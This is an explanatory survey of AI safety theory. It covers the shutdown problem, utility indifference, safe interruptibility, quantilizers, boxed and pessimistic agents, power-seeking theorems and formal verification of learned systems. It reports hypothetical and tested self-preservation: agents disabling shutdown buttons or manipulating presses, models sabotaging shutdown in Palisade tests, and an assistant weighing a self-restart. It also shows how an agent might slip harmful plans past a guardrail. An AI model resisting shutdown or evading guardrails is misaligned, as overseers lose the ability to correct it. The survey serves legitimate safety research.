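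Even a perfect realistic agent can cause problems. It might rewrite the chessboard program to report wins, because the theorem covers its utility function but not its inputs. It might also stop exploring, since trying uncertain actions lowers its expected utility. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

A trained network usually has no separate utility function to protect, and its developers change its weights from outside. The theorem would apply only if training produced something that plans like a realistic agent.

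### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to design an agent that doesn't resist correction. They took shutdown as the simplest kind and listed what the agent's utility function should achieve:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
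5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

They rejected two easy solutions. Designers could penalize deception, but the agent would look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Designers could also make the agent uncertain about its goal, as the off-switch game later did. But an agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might use this uncertainty only to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

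In their model, the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown function U_S, which applies after a press. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and people will press the button with probability 50%. Leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average. If the agent can disable the button at a loss of 1, it gets 9, so it disables the button. If shutting down were worth 20, it would want people to press the button, and might do harm to make them. Setting both values to 10 removes these incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change, for instance because it wins a lottery.

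Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the balance automatically. According to the wiki entry *utility indifference*, it was the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives an extra amount f after a press, where

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press],

and both averages assume that the agent's first action was a. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is also worth 10. If the agent wins the lottery and its normal prospects rise to 100, f rises to 98. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down after a press, and that it won't pay anything to make a press more or less likely.

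They judged the proposal insufficient because it fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would lower U_N from 10 to 9.99. If the machinery ignored the button, U_S would be 1,000 lower after a press, but f would rise by 1,000 to compensate. The agent therefore expects 10 if the machinery ignores the button and 9.99 if it obeys, so it leaves out the shutdown command.

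The other failure is that the agent can "manage the news". Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average of U_N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people would press it.

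Soares and colleagues thought this second failure might be fixable. For instance, if the agent calculated what it would get with the button disconnected, the answer would be 5 with or without the arm. They expected the failure with the machinery to be harder, because it follows from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. They also found it hard to say what shutting down means for an agent constructing a building, since stopping all its machines at once could endanger people nearby. They concluded that no solution existed yet.

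Designers can't apply the proposal directly to a trained network, because they would first need a utility function to which they can add f and a way to calculate both averages for every action.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong changed how the agent learns from a stop instead of compensating it for being stopped. They assumed that the reward is correct and that people need to stop the agent repeatedly while it learns, for example to keep a robot away from a cliff. They wanted the agent to learn neither to avoid these stops nor to seek them.

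In an example adapted from theirs, a warehouse robot earns 0.9 per round for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for taking a load outside. Once outdoors, it can earn another 1 by carrying a box in, or earn 0 by standing still until someone carries the robot in. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. If nobody interferes, repeatedly going out and coming back with a box earns 1 every round, worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Sorting forever is worth only 1.8, so the robot should go out.

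Now suppose someone stops the robot whenever it is outdoors, because of rain. Going out earns 1, then 0, and then the robot can return to sorting, so going out is worth 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.45. A robot that treats the stops as part of its task will learn to stay inside, even on dry days. It might also learn to disable the stop signal, if it could.

Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior, as if the agent itself had decided to stand still. Their scheme has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a policy for the agent to follow during the interruption, and a probability θ that the agent obeys, which rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, for every rule and every interruption policy, θ can rise in a way that the agent would eventually do as well as the best policy for the original task if the interruptions ended.

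Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it handles the agent's next action. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After an action that earns r and leads to the state s′, they move this estimate towards

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′;
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

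When someone stops the Q-learning robot outdoors, the robot lowers only its estimate for standing still. Its estimate for going out uses the best outdoor action, which is carrying a box, so that estimate remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sorting for one round first is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the robot still goes out. The Sarsa robot's estimate for going out uses the action it was forced to take, which is standing still. Standing still is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so going out is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having it use the action it would have chosen if it had not been stopped.

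The robot can only learn the value of carrying a box if it sometimes does so outdoors, so it has to ignore some of the stops. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, with its constant set to 1, it would still ignore about one in ten stops after 22,000 steps. A smaller constant makes it obey more often but learn more slowly. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the robot can't undo.

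AIXI is a poor candidate for this guarantee because it may stop exploring before it finds the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong instead modified a related uncomputable agent, which occasionally acts at random, and proved that it has a weaker version of the property in every deterministic computable world. They offered this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist being switched off.

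### Shutdown and language models

The guarantee doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language-model agents. These methods adjust the network directly to make rewarded behavior more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups them with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method of this kind could be fixed so easily.

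In 2025 Palisade Research, a US safety organisation, tested whether language models accept being shut down. The models solved simple maths problems and learned partway through that their computer was about to shut down. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. xAI's Grok 4 did so in 92.6% of runs. Its rate was 72% when it was told explicitly to allow the shutdown, and 97% when this instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn*, most of the models in a later round complied, and Palisade had no robust explanation for those that didn't.

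These results show that the problem isn't limited to idealised agents, but they don't confirm the theory's explanation. An agent whose only goal was to finish its task or keep running would have no obvious reason to resist more when the same instruction moves to the system prompt. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* describes one experiment in which resistance disappeared once the researchers gave shutdown priority over the task, and a much larger one in which some resistance remained.

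A case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 was less clear-cut. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that an internal research assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. The assistant considered setting up an external job to restart itself but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handoff notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then used it to complete the move to the new environment itself. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams didn't consider this misaligned, but said a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

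Orseau and Armstrong also wanted agents to prepare for scheduled interruptions so that these would disrupt their tasks less, and thought this might need a completely different solution. A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it would have no reason to plan a restart, but it also wouldn't write handoff notes.

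## Theorems that limit what a learning agent will do

Safe interruptibility is useful only if someone notices a danger in time to stop the agent. Other theorists looked for agents that would rarely choose a harmful action, even if their designers had not foreseen the harm.

### Choosing at random among good actions

An agent that maximizes a utility function may do anything the function doesn't penalize. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a less extreme agent, the quantilizer. Its designers supply a trusted probability distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random, in proportion to γ, from the best fraction q.

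Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and one of them would crash the market. If a crash counts as a harm of 1 and the other plans do no harm, the trader's expected harm is 0.001. If the crash plan also earns the most money, a maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of the ten most profitable plans at random, so its expected harm is 0.1.

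This is the worst that can happen with these numbers, because a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as probable as γ does. If P(a) is the probability that it takes action a, and c(a) is the harm that a does, then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a), summed over all actions.

The inequality holds for every nonnegative c, so the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a strategy took some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, the guarantee would fail if that action were the only harmful one. The best strategy within this limit takes the most useful actions as often as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

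A simpler method, drawing 100 actions from γ and taking the best, has a similar guarantee. The chance that a particular action is among the 100 is at most 100 times its probability under γ, so the expected harm in the example is again at most 0.1. Developers of language models use this method when they generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest.

The guarantee depends on γ already being safe. If the trader's expected harm were 0.02, the bound would be 2, which is more than the harm from a crash, so it would be useless to the designers. Taylor worried that even ordinary actions may have very good or very bad effects in the long run. For people these effects may cancel out, but a quantilizer could keep the bad ones and lose the good ones.

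Repeated decisions cause another problem. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and γ is a fair coin. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. With q = 0.5 each minute, the AI can always take the option it ranks higher, which makes that option only twice as probable as under the coin. Over a million minutes, however, it could write out the code of a hostile AI, which the coin would almost certainly never produce. The designers could instead apply q to the whole sequence, but choosing from the best hundredth of all sequences gives the AI only as much control as about seven yes-or-no choices, so it would hardly trade better than the coin.

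*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three games with misleading rewards. A car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, although the goal was to reach the finish line. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the gowas to move forward. In a pinball game, the score rewarded a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. Carey's quantilizers ranked recordings of human play by the misleading reward and learned to imitate only the highest-ranked ones.

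Programs that maximized the reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the real measure. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theorem applied only to pinball, where the bumper trick could make the real result worse than the score but never better. Carey proved that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, every strategy except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

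### An agent in a sealed room

A quantilizer may still seek power if people sometimes do. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to remove the motive to seek power. AIXI would take control of its own reward if it could. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes of a fixed length and maximizes only the reward of the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step of that episode.

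Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and after step 60 the agent persuades the operator to go out and seize power for it. The agent loses the rewards for the last 40 steps, and nothing the operator does outside can change the rewards for the first 60, so gaining power does not increase its total reward.

The agent also has to believe this. It plans with the single world model it considers most probable, and two models may fit its experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator types. In the other, its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which has so far always matched the number typed. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

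Cohen and colleagues therefore made the agent prefer models that need little memory during an episode. Each model is a program with an unlimited memory, which it can use only between episodes, and ℓ memory cells that it can use during them. The agent multiplies the model's initial weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program that simulates only the room during an episode can simulate the outside world afterwards. If outside events affect the current reward, however, the program has to simulate those events during the episode. If that takes three more cells and β is 0.01, the penalty alone divides the program's initial weight by a million.

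The proof that the agent eventually stops seeking outside power combines three statements:

1. The agent's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its actual behavior almost perfectly.
2. If β is small enough, this model will very probably end up using no more cells than a perfectly accurate model needs.
3. Every sufficiently accurate model in which outside power pays off uses more cells than that.

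The first two parts of the argument are theorems, given that the agent's list of possible models includes the true one. The third is an assumption, and the weakest part, because it must hold for every accurate program. Simulating a room and a city surely takes more memory than simulating the same room in the same way, but some accurate program might save memory on the room by a method nobody has thought of.

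The evidence for this assumption was slight, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledged. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Its widest layer had 8 to 24 units on tasks that take two to four numbers to describe, and 400 and 1,600 units on the two tasks that take 24 numbers. But these were different tasks, while the assumption is about how a room compares with the same room plus its surroundings.

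They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn enough from this, which happens less and less often. But no theorem covers the agent's behavior before it reaches the limit. They expected it to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This seems likely but isn't proven, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) still makes only informal claims about this period.

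Building the room is an engineering problem. Cohen and colleagues sketched a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the boxes and a formally verified operating system on the computer. If the pressure in either vacuum rose, the computer would erase its memory and explosives would destroy the whole setup. They also considered whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, and concluded that a person blocks only about one every few years.

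An agent that doesn't seek power can still give bad advice. BoMAI earns its reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues thought people could fix this by trial and error, such as by having the agent argue against its own proposals in a later episode. That is reasonable if mistakes are small, but an operator who takes a convincing but flawed drug design out of the room could do a lot of damage with it, and the agent would have no reason to cause or prevent that damage.

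### An agent that plans for the worst

BoMAI needs a sealed room, and nobody knows when its guarantee takes effect. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) described an agent whose safety guarantee needs no sealed room and covers its whole lifetime. The agent collects its most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold such as 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

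Suppose the agent has three models with weights of 70%, 27% and 3%, and can take a familiar route or a new shortcut. The familiar route is worth 0.6 in every model. The shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0 in the third. Its weighted average is 0.657, so an ordinary agent takes the shortcut. An agent that is 95% pessimistic considers only the first two models, which hold 97% of the weight, and judges each route by its lowest value in them. That value is 0.1 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the familiar route, so it takes the familiar route.

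Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy that people know to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one of its world models and one of its models of the mentor, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards 0.

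"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for any event in a class the designers choose, they can make a learning agent pessimistic enough that it will never be the first to cause the event, with a probability as close to 1 as they like. They don't have to describe the event to the agent.

The dam program shows why this works. Suppose nobody has ever closed all the gates in a flood. One of the agent's models matches the true model, except that in it, closing all the gates in a flood reduces every later reward to 0. Both models have predicted everything equally well so far, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed. If the false model started with a thousandth of the true model's weight, and the true model now has at least 10%, the false model has at least 0.01%. An agent that is 99.99% pessimistic must therefore consider it. The agent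 acts by itself only when its worst-case value is above 0, so it won't close all the gates in a flood. The designers always give at least a small reward, so the agent never sees a 0.

More complicated events require more pessimism, because their models have lower initial weights and the agent must be more pessimistic to include those models. Designers can't calculate the required level for a danger they haven't thought of, although they can choose a very high one. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster would also refuse to cure a disease that had never been cured, unless its mentor did so first.

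Like BoMAI, the agent must have the true world among its models. That requires so many models that Cohen and Hutter couldn't guarantee that any computer could update the weights in a reasonable time. They gave an algorithm that approximates the agent and hoped that practical versions would keep its properties. But they also report that in Gaskett's 2003 experiments, extreme pessimism did a simpler learning agent more harm than good.

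### Why optimal agents keep their options open

BoMAI was meant as an exception to Omohundro's claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of that claim. Its theorems describe a danger, so they can support a safety argument only by showing which designs to avoid.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. On the left is a switch that turns it off for good, and on the right is a corridor with three rooms, where it can stay in any room forever. Each of the four final states has a different reward, and the robot values the distant future almost as much as the present, so an optimal robot goes wherever the reward is highest. Four rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so the robot avoids the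 switch in three quarters of cases.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes being off the best choice with one that makes the robot stay on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms. The general theorem applies when the outcomes of one choice include a copy of the outcomes of the other. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as, roughly, the average value that an optimal agent can obtain from it across many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 3/4 and the off state has a power of 1/2.

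The theorem counts reward functions, but designers don't pick them at random. A designer who gives the off state the highest reward gets a robot that switches itself off. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxed this assumption, covering other kinds of decision-makers whose choices can be redirected by changing a parameter. That result still doesn't establish which goals training is likely to produce.

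Turner later objected when people cited the theorems as evidence that trained AI systems will seek power. He argued that results about optimal policies are weak evidence about networks trained with reinforcement learning, because the reward shapes a network's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal. This criticism seems right and applies equally to Everitt and colleagues' theorem about agents that preserve their goals.

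### Imitators that may be wrong

Developers of language models already use something like Taylor's trusted distribution. They train a network to predict human text, then train it further with rewards and penalize it for moving too far from the original predictor. The penalty grows with how much more probable the new network makes its output than the original did. Text that has become 1,024 times as probable adds 10 bits to the penalty, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

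Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may fail for very capable agents. The original network only predicts people, and its training data contain no reliable evidence about how they would act in situations that have never occurred. One hypothesis that fits all the data is that people behave normally until some new event happens, and afterwards do whatever earns the most reward. If this hypothesis takes 20 bits more to write down than the hypothesis that people always behave normally, an ideal predictor gives it about a millionth of the weight. An agent could then cause the event and maximize reward ever after, which a real person might never do, for a total penalty of only about 20 bits. If the limit is an average of a tenth of a bit per word, the agent is within it after 200 words.

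They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem may matter in practice, although they considered current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Their proposed remedy resembles the pessimistic agent. An imitator considers several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, so it never takes an action that one of them rules out. If one model gives braking 90% and swerving 10%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator brakes with probability 50%, swerves with probability 10% and asks for help the remaining 40% of the time.

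Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, applied the same caution to guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's actions and block dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he, Cohen and colleagues derived upper limits on the probability that an action does harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Their method searches for a plausible theory that gives a high probability of harm, and uses that theory's estimate. Unlike the quantilizer and the pessimistic agent, such a guardrail needs a definition of harm. The paper ends with open problems that must be solved before these limits can be used in a practical guardrail.

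*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) then proposed a whole system, "Scientist AI", that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

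The proposal avoids the motive for power described by Turner's theorems only if training produces a system that does nothing but answer questions. As a guardrail, the system would also have to estimate harm accurately for actions that a capable agent had chosen because they looked safe. If the guardrail has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly approving each harmful plan, an agent that proposes 1,000 such plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

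## Formal methods agendas for AI, 2015–2020

Engineers were putting neural networks into cars and aircraft while theorists studied idealised agents. From 2015, researchers in program verification, control engineering and industry asked what could be proved about those systems.

### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed research that would help keep AI reliable and useful. The article first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015, and over 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. It divides the technical work into four areas:

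- verification, which means proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?");
- validity, which means making sure that a system that meets them doesn't also do unwanted things ("Did I build the right system?");
- security, which means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system;
- control, which means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

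"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) illustrates a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up. A proof that it maximizes the dirt it collects would be correct, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

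Russell and colleagues wrote a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies φ, the behavior satisfies ψ". In the wet floor example, the assumption φ was false, and in the vacuum cleaner example, ψ was the wrong requirement. They argued that nobody can verify ψ itself because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to compare it with.

The property to be proved is harder to write down for an AI system than for ordinary software. The correctness of an operating system kernel like seL4 depends on a machine that its developers know, but a robot works in surroundings that its designers know only in part. One way around this is to prove only that the robot acts correctly given what it believes. Such a proof could show that a robot brakes whenever its sensor reports a wall, but it wouldn't prevent a crash if the sensor missed a glass wall.

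Learning makes verification harder still. Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees, but Russell and colleagues noted that most of them hold only in unrealistic settings and need far too many examples. In a simple version, a learner picks a classifier from a finite set H and the classifier makes no mistakes on m training images. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new images is then at most ε, provided that

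m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. To guarantee an error rate of 1%, the designers would need about 2.2 billion images. Even then, the guarantee would cover only new images from the same source, so if the training images were taken in summer, it would not cover images with snow.

Each area also has a long-term part about much more capable systems. Under verification, Russell and colleagues included the Löbian obstacle and said it was unclear whether anyone could overcome it. They proposed "containers" under security for AI systems whose goals might be wrong, and work under control on agents that don't resist being shut down.

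### Five challenges for a self-driving car

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, Berkeley researchers in formal methods and control, examined how to verify systems that learn. They argued that AI makes the system, its environment and the specification all hard to write down. They described five challenges and suggested a principle for each, using self-driving cars as their main example.

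The first challenge is modeling the environment. When engineers verify a device driver, they can let its environment do anything within stated limits. If they let the other cars on a road do anything, some car could always cause a crash, and the tool would report many crashes that would never happen in practice. The designers may not even be able to list everything on the road that matters. Seshia and colleagues proposed that the tool should work out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee the property, such as that the car can brake at 7 m/s², and that the car should check them as it drives. They had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. A check can also come too late, since a car may detect ice only when it brakes.

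The second challenge is specification, and their example is a module that distinguishes people from other objects. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to state, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. No known formula over the pixel values is true of exactly the images that contain a person. Such a formula would have to include somebody in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a van, and exclude a life-size poster and a reflection in a shop window. In practice, people label some images by hand and the network learns from these labels. The labels are then the only specification, and they don't cover unlabeled images.

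Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed specifying the behavior of the whole car. The requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and doesn't mention pedestrians. Engineers can also derive requirements for the detector from it. A car that drives at 14 m/s, reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² travels 7 m before braking and 14 m while braking, so the detector has to report a stationary obstacle in its path at least 21 m ahead.

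This removes the need to define a pedestrian only if the car treats all objects alike. A car that stops for every plastic bag would be a nuisance and might cause crashes behind it. A designer who wants it to ignore bags again needs a way to distinguish them from pedestrians. The proof must still connect the pixels to the real distance, so part of the problem moves from the specification into the model of the camera and the street.

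The third challenge is modeling a system that learns, which is hard because a network has a huge number of parameters and may change as it sees new data. Seshia and colleagues wanted simplified models of networks that keep track of uncertainty. For instance, if the detector misses between 1% and 3% of pedestrians, the proof should hold for every rate in that range. They also hoped that learning programs would explain their predictions in a form verification tools could use.

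The fourth is generating training and test data. Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, but a random change may produce a picture that no camera would take. They proposed generating examples at random under formal constraints. For street scenes, a hard constraint might be that no pedestrian stands inside a car, a soft constraint that most scenes resemble real ones, and a randomness requirement that no scene comes up too often.

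The last challenge is scale. A car combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and no algorithm can always decide whether even a simple model of such a system can reach a given state. Seshia and colleagues suggested looking for restricted classes of problems that tools can solve, or accepting methods that may miss violations. They also wanted tools that calculate how close a system comes to violating a requirement, because a program can then search for the worst case.

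A later revision combined the last two challenges into one about computational tools and added a fifth, designing systems to be correct from the start. It described this as difficult or impossible in many cases, including self-driving cars, and so proposed adding a simple, verified backup that takes over when the complex part misbehaves. The robot at the wall could let a neural network steer and switch to the proven braking rule when the wall is near. This works well if the switch has its own reliable sensor, but not if it depends on the same network.

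The published journal version lists three principles for each challenge, fifteen in all. It also relaxes the 2016 definition of verified AI from systems that are provably correct to systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness.

### DeepMind's agenda

DeepMind had its own group for robust and verified deep learning. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post first titled "Towards Robust and Verified AI", defined a bug as any behavior inconsistent with a system's specification. Their specifications were mathematical relations between a network's inputs and outputs. In their example, a network classifies a picture as a sloth with more than 99% confidence, but after a change of at most 0.0078 per pixel, it classifies the picture as a race car with more than 99% confidence. A specification can require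 the classification to stay the same under every change up to that size.

One of three kinds of work Kohli and colleagues proposed was to search for a system's worst failures instead of testing it on random cases. With this method, they took minutes to find failures of learning agents that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed. Some agents navigated 3D mazes as well as people on average but failed completely in surprisingly simple mazes.

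Another approach was to train networks to meet a specification. The group computed limits on how much a network's outputs can change when its inputs change slightly, and used these limits in training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, this lowered the proven maximum error rate under attack compared with the best earlier methods.

Kohli and colleagues' third approach was to prove that a trained network meets its specification for all inputs in a given range, which was still hard for large networks. They acknowledged that most of this research concerned small changes to images, and that correct behavior is often hard to specify. They suggested that future systems might learn specifications from partial descriptions and human feedback.

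### Assured Autonomy

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced Assured Autonomy, a programme for vehicles that learn (DARPA, 2017). Its manager, Sandeep Neema, said that existing safety standards assumed a human operator and a system that stops learning once it is in use. In his briefing *Assured Autonomy* (2017), he cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing could require 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

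DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* described the aim as "continual assurance", in which engineers would provide evidence of safety at the design stage and the system would monitor and update it during operation. Neema's briefing gave illustrative targets for the last of three phases. Tools should handle systems with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components, and monitoring should use no more than 10% of a system's resources. The number of physical trials should fall by a factor of 1,000, from the existing 10,000–100,000 to 10–100.

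In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied VerifAI, a toolkit from Seshia's group, to a Boeing system called TaxiNet. Its neural network uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to it, and an ordinary controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. For most tests, the researchers started it up to 8 m away and required it to get within 1.5 m in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second simulation ended.

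The researchers ran over 4,000 simulations with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. In the failed cases, the controller always succeeded when given the true position and angle, so the network was at fault. The network did poorly in the early morning, where another runway crossed, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared after the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator.

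The researchers then trained the network on a new set of images from the same range of conditions. The best retrained version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, although it still failed at the crossing. These figures were measured in a flight simulator, so they don't prove anything about untested conditions. The formal requirement defined failure exactly, so a program could search for it. The engineers also learned more from a list of failed runs than they would have from a bare statement that no proof existed.

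The first phase also included trials with real vehicles, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). A small test aircraft detected and avoided an obstacle while taxiing, and it stopped when something obscured its camera. On an army vehicle, HRL Laboratories combined computer-checked proofs about models of learned components with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from the model. An undersea vehicle inspected a structure on the seafloor without a prior map of the area. DARPA reported no figures for Neema's targets, and Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

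The programme also set up a neural network verification competition, according to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*. In a 2022 call for proposals for a later programme, DARPA wrote that researchers now had ways to assess whether systems were correct and safe, but that high levels of autonomy "remain elusive".

### Compared with agent foundations

MIRI's agent foundations research also aimed at proofs about AI, but the two kinds of work differ in almost everything else.

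| | What they wanted to prove | About which system | Against which danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues | The whole system keeps a stated property, such as a minimum distance | Vehicles with learned parts | Accidents |
| Kohli and colleagues | Outputs have a stated relation to inputs | One trained network | Rare failures and manipulated inputs |
| DARPA | Safety holds at the design stage and during operation | Military vehicles that learn | Accidents and failed missions |
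| MIRI | An agent approves only successors that keep its goals | Idealised agents that reason about themselves | A self-improving AI whose goals change |

The verification researchers worked with real systems but lacked complete specifications or models of the environment, while MIRI defined its agents exactly but had no system that fitted the definitions. A tiling theorem, which concerns whether an agent can approve its successors, would not have helped with the aircraft's shadow, because a taxiing system has no successors.

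A monitor with a verified backup works for a pedestrian detector because the detector makes mistakes but doesn't try to deceive the monitor. The kind of AI that Omohundro worried about would look for gaps in the monitor's model, so this method would need proofs that hold even then. Requirements are also harder to specify for such an AI. "Keep a minimum distance" covers much of what people want from a moving car, but no similarly short requirement is known for a machine that can act in any area of life.

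### People and documents in both camps

Russell is the clearest link, since he co-wrote both the research priorities and the first papers on assistance games. The priorities cite both seL4 and MIRI's work on self-trust and corrigibility, and the acknowledgments include Muehlhauser of MIRI and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. In a longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the Future of Life Institute, led by Tegmark, thanked Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* still described many of its research directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities.

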